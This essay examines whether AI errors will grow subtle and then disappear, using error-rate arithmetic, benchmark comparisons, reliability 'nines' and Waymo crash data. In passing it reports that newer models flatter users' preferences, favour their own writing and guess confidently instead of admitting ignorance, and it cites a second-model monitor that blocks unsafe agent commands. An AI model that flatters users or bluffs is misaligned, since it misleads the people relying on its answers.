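# Will AI errors become hard to notice and then disappear from most tasks?

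## What the forecast claims and how errors are counted

Programs that write text and code on request, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, make mistakes such as inventing quotations, getting dates wrong and leaving out things the user needed. A common forecast is that AI systems will first make only mistakes that are hard to notice, and then make almost none on most tasks.

Two news reports in spring 2026 presented the middle stage of that forecast as a worry. Katherine Blunt's Wall Street Journal article of 14 April, "AI Is Getting Smarter. Catching Its Mistakes Is Getting Harder", opened with Chad Olson, who was confused when his Gemini chatbot told him his calendar included a family reunion planning session. In May, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* argued that users easily catch an obvious hallucination (a false statement that a language model presents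 as fact) but miss a plausible false citation or an error in a mostly correct summary. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who co-founded an AI company, told Axios that fewer hallucinations did not comfort him, just as nobody feels better on hearing that most of the iceberg is under water.

Klein's iceberg has two measurements, its size and the part that shows, and evidence about one does not settle the other.

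### Three claims

The forecast breaks into three claims, and a person can hold the first without the other two.

The first claim is that obvious errors decline first. An obvious error is one that an ordinary user notices on reading the output, without checking anything outside it. There is a plausible reason to expect this order. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering from an AI safety organisation, argues that easy checking helps in two ways: developers can train a system against the check, and the system can keep using the check while it works to find and fix its own mistakes. The post is about kinds of task. Applying its argument to kinds of error is a small further step, since an obvious error is by definition easy to check for.

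The second claim is that the errors that remain are harder to notice. Its weak form is that a larger share of them are subtle, meaning that a competent reader usually misses them unless they check them against something outside the output. This is almost pure arithmetic. If a system makes eight obvious errors and two subtle ones in a hundred answers, and developers remove seven of the obvious ones, subtle errors rise from a fifth of the total to two thirds, though their number hasn't changed. The strong form is that stronger systems make errors that are individually harder to spot, which needs evidence. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides some. In that study, 15 language models judged one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and the stronger models' wrong answers were harder to detect. All 15 are well behind the systems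 of late 2026. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, made the same point about people checking AI output in *On Working with Wizards*, published in One Useful Thing: "the better it gets, the harder it becomes to know if it's wrong".

The third claim, that errors eventually vanish from most tasks, does not follow from the first. A system can improve a great deal on average and still fail occasionally at nearly every task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) illustrates this with two ways of scoring repeated attempts. One counts a task as done if any attempt succeeds, the other only if all of them do. If each of five independent attempts has a 90% chance of success, the first score is 99.999% and the second is 59%. The paper found that the two scores diverged in real agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps) and that the reliability of reasoning models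 had improved more slowly than their accuracy.

Four views of the forecast have serious defenders. They agree on the first claim and part over the other two.

| View | Obvious errors shrink first | The errors that remain are harder to notice | Errors vanish from most tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors will fade from most tasks | Yes | Yes, for a time | Yes |
| Rare errors will outlast common ones | Yes | Not necessarily: a rare error may be obvious | No, a long tail of unusual cases remains |
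| Some errors cannot be trained away | Yes | Left open | No |
| Training leaves the errors nobody notices | Yes | Yes, because training removes what people notice | No, though it may look that way |

The entrepreneur Amr Awadallah denies the third claim most flatly. *A.I. Hallucinations Are Getting Worse* (Metz and Weise, 2025) quotes him as saying that hallucination "will never go away". Optimists have for some years been predicting dates by which it will disappear.

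### Rare errors and subtle errors

An error here is an output that, judged by what the task required, is wrong or leaves out something needed. Counting omissions matters because readers can easily miss them when nothing on the page looks wrong. Axios described a Yale study in which AI-drafted clinical notes often left out important details, including how long the patient had had symptoms.

The failure rate is the share of attempts at a task that contain an error serious enough to make the result unacceptable. A rare error is one that occurs in a small share of attempts. Rarity is therefore a matter of counting, and subtlety a matter of what a reader can see, and all four combinations occur:

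- Common and obvious. Researchers in 2015 showed an image-recognition network picture after picture of pure static, and it labelled them "robin", "armadillo" and "peacock", the robin with more than 99.5% certainty. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* retells the case. Anyone looking at the picture could see the mistake.
- Common and subtle. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much*, a BBC study of 2025 found that chatbots had altered or made up about one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles. An invented quotation reads like a real one until somebody opens the article.
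- Rare and obvious. A chatbot answers one request in fifty thousand in the wrong language. The user laughs and asks again.
- Rare and subtle. An engineer gets a set of structural calculations that look fine, as thousands before them did and were, and the building comes down in the first storm. The example is the Straits Times columnist's, who adds that such mistakes are a problem even when the average quality is excellent.

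Human work has errors of the last sort too. Mollick gave the AI system GPT-5 Pro the paper that launched his academic career. The paper had taken him over a year to write and had passed peer review at a major journal. GPT-5 Pro found a small inconsistency between two tables that no reader had ever reported.

Errors do not have to become rare before they become hard to see. The clearest example is an audit of a language model that Apple runs on its own devices. Of 3,019 short answers that the model gave with high confidence, 2,161 were wrong. The auditors compared the right and wrong answers on 15 features a user could see, such as length, hedging and readability. The differences that survived statistical correction were negligible, and *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) concludes that there is "no user-visible tell". The 72 per cent error rate applies to the auditors' test questions,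 and the rate for an iPhone owner's everyday questions would presumably be different.

Whether an error is subtle also depends on what other information the reader has. In late 2025 a data analyst in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and read in the AI-written summary above the search results that there were no credible reports of his death. He was confused at first, then saw a headline about the death directly beneath the summary. Without that headline, the error would have been subtle. The form of the answer matters too. Hindustan Times' *We taught machines to generate answers* compares two mathematical results from 2026. One, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found with an Anthropic model, was 216 characters long, and a person could check it by hand within a day. The other, an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture of Paul Erdős, ran to about 125 pages,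 and nine mathematicians wrote another nineteen pages to make it comprehensible. A mistake on page 90 of the second would be far harder to find than a mistake in the first, regardless of how often either model makes mistakes.

### The unnoticed error rate

Frequency and visibility come together in one quantity. Call whoever or whatever judges an output the checker: a person, a program or another AI model. The checker's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, which Zhou and colleagues call the true negative rate. Then

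unnoticed error rate = failure rate × (1 − catch rate).

An older system might fail 10% of the time, with users catching 90% of the failures, while a newer one might fail 2% of the time, with users catching half of the failures.

| | Failure rate | Catch rate | Errors noticed per 100 outputs | Errors missed per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 10% | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Newer system | 2% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

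The failure rate has dropped to a fifth of its earlier level, but the share of errors that go unnoticed has risen fivefold, from 10% to 50%. The user now sees one mistake in a hundred instead of nine, but still unknowingly passes on one in a hundred to a client or a patient.

Errors that are harder to notice can offset only a limited fall in the failure rate. The share of errors that people miss cannot exceed 100%, so if it starts at 10%, it can grow at most tenfold. If the failure rate falls by more than a factor of ten, the rate of unnoticed errors must fall too, even if people stop catching errors altogether. This is why the speed at which failure rates fall matters so much to the dispute.

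A 90% catch rate is optimistic for human checkers. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers from Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged an AI's answers on facts, bias and unsafe actions. Working alone, they caught 36.7% of the wrong answers. With an AI assistant, they caught only 20.6%, though their overall accuracy hardly changed because the assistant helped them when the original answer was right. With these catch rates and a 10% failure rate, the formula gives between 6% and 8% of all outputs as wrong and unnoticed. To reduce that to 1% with unaided checkers like these, the system could fail no more than about 1.6% of the time. The participants, unlike most users, had been told to look for mistakes, and there is reason to think attention drops further as errors become rare.

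A checker that rejects every answer has a perfect catch rate but is useless, so Zhou and colleagues also measure how often a checker accepts correct answers.

The figures so far are rates, and the number of errors can rise while the rate falls. If use grows from 1,000 outputs to 10,000 while the failure rate falls from 10% to 2%, the number of errors doubles from 100 to 200. At the catch rates in the table, unnoticed errors rise from 10 to 100.

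Growth on that scale is plausible. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that the company processes more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, nearly seven times the roughly 480 trillion of a year earlier. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. The increase overstates the growth in answers, perhaps by a lot. The technology news site The Decoder objected to an earlier Google figure of this kind, arguing that tokens mostly measure computing effort and that a model that reasons at length can use thousands of them on a single reply.

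*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article available through the Miami Herald, gives both an error rate and an error count for AI Overviews, Google's search summaries. The start-up Oumi tested the Overviews for the Times on 4,326 questions and found that the share of wrong answers fell from 15% to 9% between October 2025 and February 2026. The article also estimates that Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on more than five trillion searches a year. Nine per cent of those searches is about 51 million an hour, but this assumes that every search brings up an Overview and that real searches go wrong as often as test questions do. Google disputes the second assumption and says that the reference answers Oumi used for scoring contain mistakes. The hourly count is best read as an upper estimate. The fall in the rate is more reliable because Oumi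 asked the same questions both times. However, among the correct answers, the share whose linked pages did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%, making it harder for readers to confirm answers by following the links.

### What "disappear" can mean

People who say that errors will disappear from most tasks may mean that nobody will observe any. Mollick wrote of GPT-5 Pro, "I haven't found an error yet, but that doesn't mean there aren't any". The rate of observed errors is the failure rate times the share of failures that people catch, so it reaches zero if the AI stops failing or if people stop catching its failures.

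Others mean that the system errs less often than a person would. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he suspected that AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways" (Business Today, 2025). This standard is fair for deciding whom to employ, but it allows many errors, since people make many, and it depends on which people the system is compared with. Surprising errors are also a difficulty, because a reviewer who knows where a tired colleague slips may look in the wrong places.

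The third meaning is economic: errors are too few to be worth checking for. Measured in time, checking is worthwhile when the failure rate, times the share of errors caught, times the time lost to an undetected error, exceeds the time spent checking. Suppose a check takes five minutes and an undetected error wastes four hours. If the checker catches 90% of errors, checking is worthwhile when more than 2.3% of outputs are wrong. If the checker catches only 10%, the threshold rises to 21%. A system that fails one time in ten can therefore stop being worth checking because its errors have become harder to see, even if it makes just as many. Mollick recommends that users ask whether an output is "useful enough for this purpose", which is sensible when the stakes are low. But this means accepting some errors, so a decline in checking is not evidence that errors have disappeared.

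### Which tasks count as "most"

"Most tasks" is also ambiguous in the forecast. One way to make it measurable is to track the failure rate on a fixed list of tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, using more than 6,000 text-based work tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Experienced workers rated each AI output on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means usable without edits. The researchers project that if recent trends last, the best models will reach that mark on most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, or 85% to 96% if the bar is the quality of an average worker. They call this an upper bound, because progress may slow. Even at 88% to 97%, between one output in eight and one in 33 would still need fixing. Raters can also only score what they notice, so an output rated 7 may well contain a subtle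 error.

Another way to count errors is to look at the tasks people actually give an AI system, which tend to get harder as the system improves. Suppose someone gives a system 90 easy tasks, on which it fails 2% of the time, and 10 hard ones, on which it fails 20% of the time. It fails on average 3.8 times per 100 tasks. A year later, both failure rates have halved, but the user now gives it equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. The average rises to 5.5 failures per 100 tasks, even though the system has improved at both kinds.

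The argument is clear, but it is less clear whether this is happening. The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), which tracks how people use its Claude models, describes a shift within one year from conversations to long-running work that Claude carries out largely on its own. In the median chat that produces a blog post, the user and Claude go back and forth 13 times, whereas in Claude Code, the company's tool for such independent work, the user writes a single prompt. That removes a dozen points at which a person might have noticed an error. An earlier edition put Claude's success rate at 66% on tasks that need a college degree, slightly below the 70% on tasks that need less than a high-school education.

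But new users bring easy tasks. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude's website between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because more casual users had signed up. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* described Claude usage in the same data as "getting simpler" as it spread. Experienced users may be moving to harder work while newcomers bring simple requests, such as asking for recipes, and an average over both groups would hide the errors that experienced users encounter.

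## The view that errors will fade from most tasks

People who expect errors to fade think that AI systems make mistakes for several separate reasons, and that developers have a remedy for each. No single remedy has to be very good. If each of five remedies removes half of the errors that the others leave, one error in 32 remains, and the next generation of models starts from that lower error rate.

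This view also allows for some errors to remain. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, the mathematician Atsushi Suzuki accepts that language models will always produce some false statements, but argues that these can become too rare to matter. Accountants rely on pocket calculators even though they fail on the infinitely many sums that are too long for their displays.

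### The remedies

More and better training fills gaps in what a model knows and removes bad habits that people have noticed. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports, citing the journal Nature, on an analysis of 50 such habits that researchers described between late 2022 and late 2025. The analysts gave the original prompts to 20 newer models. Nearly half of the habits had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after they were first described. Overcomplicated answers to simple sums disappeared within about six weeks, while a tendency to describe Black women as resilient disproportionately often lasted more than three years. Three habits got worse: newer models are quicker to approve of what users like, favour their own writing more strongly and are worse at producing random numbers. The analysis appeared in a blog post and was not peer reviewed.

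Optimists expect this to continue because complaints show developers what to fix. OpenAI tests new models on ChatGPT conversations that users have flagged for factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's September flagship made substantially fewer errors on these conversations than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement was especially large when the models had little time to think, which suggests that much of it came from training rather than longer deliberation. Gordon Crovitz, in *AI gets accurate*, argued in late 2023 that AI companies also have a financial reason to improve accuracy, because they sell to firms and governments that insist on trustworthy answers, whereas social media companies can profit from misinformation.

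Reasoning before answering reduces slips in multi-step work, such as a dropped minus sign or a condition ignored halfway through. In training, the model writes out its working, tries different strategies and earns a reward when the result is right. Where a computer can check the result, developers can continue this training without paying people to grade each attempt. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 97.6% for Astra and 83.0% for Sol.

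But longer thought can't supply a fact that the model never learned. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short, difficult factual questions, its reasoning model o4-mini was wrong about 75% of the time, according to The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* (2025). More thought isn't always better, either. In an anecdotal test with a single prompt, described in *Bigger models are not the way*, the blogger arrowtsx (2026) asked two models for Python code that had to meet an impossible requirement. DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned for almost four minutes and confidently gave a wrong answer, while GLM-5.2 recognised the problem after 12 seconds.

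A model can avoid errors by looking up facts and running code for calculations instead of relying on its memory, which is where wrong dates and outdated prices come from. NewsGuard, which Crovitz runs with a partner, found in 2023 that ChatGPT and Google's Bard spread false news claims 80% to 98% of the time when testers prompted them to. Microsoft then gave Copilot access to NewsGuard's catalogue of false claims, and Crovitz reports that Copilot identified claims in the catalogue as false. Microsoft was a NewsGuard customer, so he had an interest in saying this. The gain should last because an editor can update a database in minutes, while a model's memory doesn't change until the next training run.

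A model that looks things up can still misread what it finds, as when Google's AI summary denied Hulk Hogan's death. Developers claim progress on misreading too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model misrepresented files, tool results and earlier messages significantly less than previous models did.

A system can also avoid a wrong answer by saying that it doesn't know. *Why language models hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, attributes hallucination to training and tests that reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. Its remedy is to change the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with probability *p* of being right gains 2*p* − 1 points on average by answering, so it should answer only when *p* is above one half. If wrong answers lost no points, the model would score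 higher on average by guessing whenever it had any chance of being right.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which models can't look anything up, shows how much this could achieve. GPT-5.5 set a record of 57% correct answers, but in 86% of the remaining cases it guessed instead of abstaining, according to the newsletter writer karozieminski. That makes about 37 wrong answers and 6 admissions of ignorance per 100 questions. GLM-5.2 guessed in 28% of the cases it didn't answer correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 94%, according to arrowtsx. A model with GPT-5.5's knowledge and GLM-5.2's guessing rate would give 12 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 37. Such a wide spread between models on sale at the same time suggests that the amount of guessing is partly the developer's choice.

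Models may already have the information they need to abstain at the right moments. Raza Habib, the founder of an AI start-up, argued this at a Fortune conference, as Royle reported in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (2024). He said that a model is well calibrated (its stated confidence matches how often it is right) until developers train it on human preferences. Habib thought that preserving calibration the model has already learned should be much easier than creating it.

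An "I don't know" is still a failure if the user needed the answer, but everybody notices it. By turning subtle errors into obvious ones, this remedy makes the forecast's middle stage, in which errors are hard to notice, less likely.

Another model may catch errors that get past these remedies. Amr Awadallah thinks hallucination will never go away, but his company, Vectara, is building a detector for it. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* describes how an automatic editor might work with such a detector to correct errors before a user sees them. Optimists expect this kind of checking to keep improving because a better model can also be a better checker.

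Some figures from OpenAI make that less certain. Its coding tool Codex has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model blocks commands it judges unsafe. On an internal safety benchmark for computer use, OpenAI reports that Auto-review lowered Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3%, but Astra's only from 2.4% to 1.8%. It removed four fifths of the weaker model's failures and a quarter of the stronger one's. These failures are unsafe actions rather than false statements, and Astra had so few that the second comparison is shaky. But if errors in general behaved this way, the effects of the remedies would not multiply to give the figure of one in 32, because each remedy would remove a smaller share of the errors that the others had left.

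### Predictions with dates

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, replied, "Bet?" The scientist and author Gary Marcus said he had already offered to bet Suleyman $25,000 and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to double it. According to Crovitz, Marcus later added that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time.

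By that definition, the forecast did better than it sounds. Oumi found that 15% of answers in Google's AI Overviews were wrong in October 2025, which is within Suleyman's margin. Models exceeded that margin on harder questions without a search engine. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on about 26% of SimpleQA in 2025, and GPT-5.5 on about 37% of AA-Omniscience in 2026. Suleyman and Marcus would have had to agree on a set of questions before either could win. Marcus also thought a 20% error rate was far too high for news or medical information, which is hard to dispute.

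Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made his prediction at a university in Delhi the same month, when a professor who uses AI to invent recipes asked him about hallucinated ingredients. Altman expected hallucination to be much less of a problem after "a year and a half, two years", when "we won't still talk about these", as O'Brien reported in *Tech experts are starting to doubt...* (2023). Two years later, in June 2025, Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) faulted AI companies for putting speed and scale first. That gives optimists some comfort, because a problem that companies have neglected may still be solvable.

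A more exact forecast failed in the same month, when Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) resolved as No. The question asked whether OpenAI would, by 30 June 2025, cut hallucinations to one-fifth of GPT-4's rate at launch.

Habib, a former research intern at Google, said in April 2024 that the problem would be solvable "within a year". Two years later, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell acknowledged AI hallucinations in its own work, as Parekh notes in *AI Hallucinations, the 'Forever Problem' in AI & Humans*. Bill Gates wrote in July 2023 that models could learn "over time" to distinguish fact from fiction, but he gave no date.

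New AI models have nearly stopped inventing citations, a notorious error that lawyers were discovering in their AI-drafted briefs in 2023. In the analysis that UA.News describes, new models never or almost never cited an academic source that doesn't exist. Fabricated references in scientific papers have still increased since 2023. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, thinks this is probably because more people use language models, including some old ones.

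Altman's forecast doesn't include a stage in which errors become hard to notice. Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist and one of his critics, told O'Brien that even if developers tuned models to be right more often, the remaining failures would probably be obscure and harder for readers to notice. But she rejected the idea that errors would eventually fade, and called the problem unfixable.

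Citation errors may already be changing in the way Bender describes. As models invented fewer sources, Google's correct Overviews more often included links that did not fully support them. This error is harder to notice because someone has to read the source to find it, while a quick search exposes a source that doesn't exist. The two findings concern different systems, so they suggest but don't prove a shift from one error to the other.

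### Changes from one model to the next

Developers' comparisons of successive models are better evidence of whether errors are declining than anyone's predicted date for their disappearance, although developers rarely measure the same thing in the same way. In June 2026 Anthropic called hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 "markedly improved" over the previous version. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the model behind free ChatGPT improved and then slipped back during the autumn.

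| Models | Measure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini (2025) | Wrong answers on SimpleQA | About 75% to about 26% | The Day After AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | "Internal hallucination benchmark" | 12.2% to 4.2% | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Right minus wrong answers on AA-Omniscience | Slightly lower, within the margin of error | Anthropic |
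| GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) to GPT-6 Luna (7 October) | Six measures of factual error | Lower | Infobae |
| GPT-6 Luna, 7 October to 29 October 2026 | The same six measures | Higher on all six, but still below August | Infobae |

The benchmark behind the figure for Astra seems to measure how often a model claims abilities or tools that it lacks, which is a small part of what people mean by hallucination. OpenAI's announcement describes a threefold reduction in false claims about the model's own capabilities, which roughly matches the fall from 12.2% to 4.2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) presents the figure as the model's hallucination rate, but also points out that nobody outside OpenAI had reproduced the company's results when Astra came out.

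A newer model can give its users both more right answers and more wrong ones. Mythos 5.1 did so because it abstained less often than Mythos 5. Its net score was 0.57, so at most 21.5% of its answers were wrong, and fewer if it abstained at all. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a newer version of the test with 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes that score as far from consistent reliability. These tests forbid looking things up, so users with a search tool should get fewer errors.

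The setback in free ChatGPT came with an update that OpenAI made to shorten replies and reduce flattery. On the company's health questions, replies became about 12% shorter and scores fell. OpenAI has not shown that brevity caused the extra factual errors. Still, it released a less accurate version because that version was better in other ways, and the optimists' argument from commercial incentives has to account for such releases. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer flagship models, listed in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

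### How much the missed dates count

A forecast can be late and still right about the direction. Suleyman, Altman and Habib named deadlines without a measured trend behind them, unlike the MIT projection for 2030, so their missed deadlines are stronger evidence about their sense of timing than about the technology. Most comparisons between models show error rates falling, and invented references went from a scandal to a rarity in about three years. Anyone who concluded in June 2025 that AI errors were permanent would have been wrong about invented references.

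This defence supports the claim that errors are falling, but the optimists' view also requires errors to keep falling until few are left. If every generation matched the threefold cut on OpenAI's benchmark, two more would lower the error rate from 4.2% to about 0.5%. The results for Mythos 5.1 and free ChatGPT are reasons to doubt that every generation will.

A more serious objection is that the largest gains came on tasks where answers are easy to check. FrontierMath problems have definite solutions, and Astra missed 86% fewer points on them than Sol did. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Astra missed none. The reduction was only 11% on HealthBench Professional, which scores replies to clinicians, and 5% on OpenAI's internal design tasks. If developers can train away errors only where they can check answers easily, the gains may never reach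 much of ordinary work.

The pattern has exceptions. ExploitGym also tests whether an attack works, yet Astra removed only 17% of Sol's shortfall there, so easy checking doesn't guarantee fast progress. On AutomationBench, a test of professional work, the score rose from 18.1% to 41.4% in a model that OpenAI had trained specifically for professional settings.

Optimists can add that developers are learning to check more kinds of work. In HealthBench Professional, for example, another AI model grades each reply against a list of things a good answer should contain. Once somebody has written such a list, developers can train a model to satisfy it. But the list is only a rough measure of a good answer. OpenAI warns that longer replies can score higher simply because they have more chances to match an item, and it now deducts points for length.

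## The view that rare errors will outlast common ones

Even where answers are easy to check, developers can fix only the failures they have found, and they find the frequent ones first. Some people therefore expect today's common mistakes to disappear while many rare ones remain. Each would be too rare for anyone to prepare for, but together they would keep causing problems for years.

### The march of nines

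Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, calls progress along this scale a "march of nines". In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first. He said his team got through perhaps two or three nines in about five years at Tesla.

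His caution goes back to around 2014, when a friend at Waymo, the driverless-car company, arranged a ride for him around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought a product was very close. But one flawless ride is weak evidence. A car that fails on one ride in ten will still give nine visitors out of ten a good ride, and none of those nine could tell it from a car that fails on one ride in 100,000.

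Karpathy expected AI agents to need about a decade of work before people could use them as they would an employee or an intern. He applied the comparison with driving only to tasks where failure does serious harm. In his view, that includes production software, where one mistake can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers, but not most "vibe coding", in which people let an AI write casual programs. For casual work, 99% reliability may be enough, and the forecast could come true early.

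Long tasks need more nines of reliability per step than short ones. Nikhil Mungel, an engineer writing as a guest in VentureBeat, gives the example of a task with ten steps that must all succeed. If each step works 90% of the time, the whole task works 35% of the time. At 99% per step, the task works 90% of the time, and at 99.9%, it works 99% of the time. To be as reliable as a single step, a ten-step task therefore needs about one extra nine per step, and a hundred-step task needs about two. This calculation holds only if steps fail independently and nobody repairs mistakes along the way. Mungel warns that in practice, shared causes of failure, such as a login outage, will dominate unless engineers deal with them separately.

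### Why testing finds the common failures first

A failure mode is a recurring kind of error that has one cause and that developers could correct with one fix. A driverless car might have one failure mode involving flooded roads and another involving police hand signals.

Suppose a mode spoils a share *p* of all attempts. The chance that *n* tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very nearly e^(−*pn*). If developers fix each mode the first time they see it, the mode still causes its share *p* of failures when the tests have missed it, and none otherwise. Its expected contribution after *n* tests is therefore *p* × e^(−*pn*), and adding up all the modes gives

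expected remaining failure rate = Σ *p* e^(−*pn*).

A system might have one failure mode that spoils 5% of attempts, ten that spoil 0.5% each and a thousand that spoil 0.005% each. Each group spoils 5% of attempts in total, so the system would start with a failure rate of 15%.

| Tests | One mode at 5% | Ten modes at 0.5% | A thousand modes at 0.005% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 15% |
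| 100 | 0.03% | 3.03% | 4.98% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.03% | 4.76% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 3.03% | 3.0% |
| 100,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The first thousand tests remove two thirds of the failures, but the next nine thousand remove only about a third of the rest. A developer looking at that second stretch might well conclude that the method had stopped working. By then, almost every failure comes from a mode that causes one attempt in 20,000 to fail, so a user who reports a failure is unlikely to see the same one again.

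After 100,000 tests, however, the tail has nearly gone too. Rare errors outlast common ones in this example, but they don't last for ever, because no mode is rarer than 0.005%. The tail would never end only if rarer modes always remained after developers removed the current ones.

The classic evidence that real faults are distributed this way comes from conventional software. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM studied when customers should install fixes for faults they had not yet run into. He modelled each fault in the company's products as causing failures at random, at its own rate, while the program ran. He found that most of the benefit came from removing a relatively small number of high-rate faults, which turned up early in a product's life. The many faults discovered later caused failures so rarely that a typical customer did better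 to install a fix only after running into the fault.

Adams argued, in part, that a fix can introduce a new fault. When a fault is rare enough, that risk outweighs the benefit of removing it. Developers may therefore leave some rare errors in place even though they know exactly what they are. His evidence concerns programs that people wrote line by line, and language models may have a different mix of rare and common faults.

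### How much work a nine takes

Karpathy's rule is more encouraging than it sounds. If each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, the failure rate falls tenfold each time that work is done, and reaching five nines (99.999%) takes only five times as much work as reaching one (90%).

Finding failures by chance is much less efficient. If a system has one failure mode at 10%, one at 1%, one at 0.1% and so on without end, the formula gives a failure rate of 0.047% after 1,000 tests and 0.0047% after 10,000. Each further nine of reliability takes ten times as many tests, because a failure mode that is ten times as rare takes ten times as long to appear.

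| Reliability | Total work if each nine costs the same | Total work if each nine costs ten times the last |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 111 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1,111 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 11,111 |

If the first nine of reliability took a month, reaching the fifth would take five months under one law and more than nine centuries under the other. Much of the disagreement over how long rare errors will last is about which law is more accurate.

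Both laws can hold at once if testing keeps speeding up. Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek report from March 2026, notes that Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000. If experience grows tenfold in about two years, a nine that needs ten times the experience takes just as long, which is roughly the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla. The match is probably luck, and such growth can't last. From 500,000 rides a week, Waymo could grow tenfold only two or three more times before it carried as many passengers as Uber did in 2025. Chatbot developers face the same limit, but it is further off because their products already handle far more requests than Waymo provides rides.

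Developers can also look for rare failures instead of waiting for them. A driverless-car company can flood a road on a test track, and a software company can ask a model to invent awkward inputs. Deliberate search reduces the work needed for each extra nine of reliability, bringing it closer to the constant amount in Karpathy's law, but only for situations that developers think to test.

### Driverless cars in late 2026

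Karpathy said in 2025 that self-driving was "nowhere near done". He argued that Waymo had very few cars, ran them uneconomically and relied on remote workers whom passengers couldn't see, though he admitted he didn't know the company's specifics.

The part about very few cars is out of date. Waymo now operates in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. By the company's count, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that over that distance they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety,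 the American car insurers' research body, independently checked an earlier 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The institute's figures show an improvement of about half a nine on human driving, and Waymo's figure for serious crashes is an improvement of a little more than one nine.

How many nines Waymo has depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives the state regulator's third-quarter data. Waymo reported 201 collisions in 4.08 million rides, counting even the lightest contact. That is about one per 20,000 rides, or four nines. But remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, about four times per 100 rides. If needing help counts as a failure, Waymo may have only one nine.

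Collisions fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest of the seven quarters on record, while stops for remote help stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles. Such a stop is similar to a chatbot responding "I don't know."

Waymo's worst problems in 2026 came from unusual situations. It had begun driving passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, it stopped freeway service in May, partly because its cars had tried to drive through construction sites, then recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July. In November 2026, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone, and another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California then barred Waymo from every freeway in the state.

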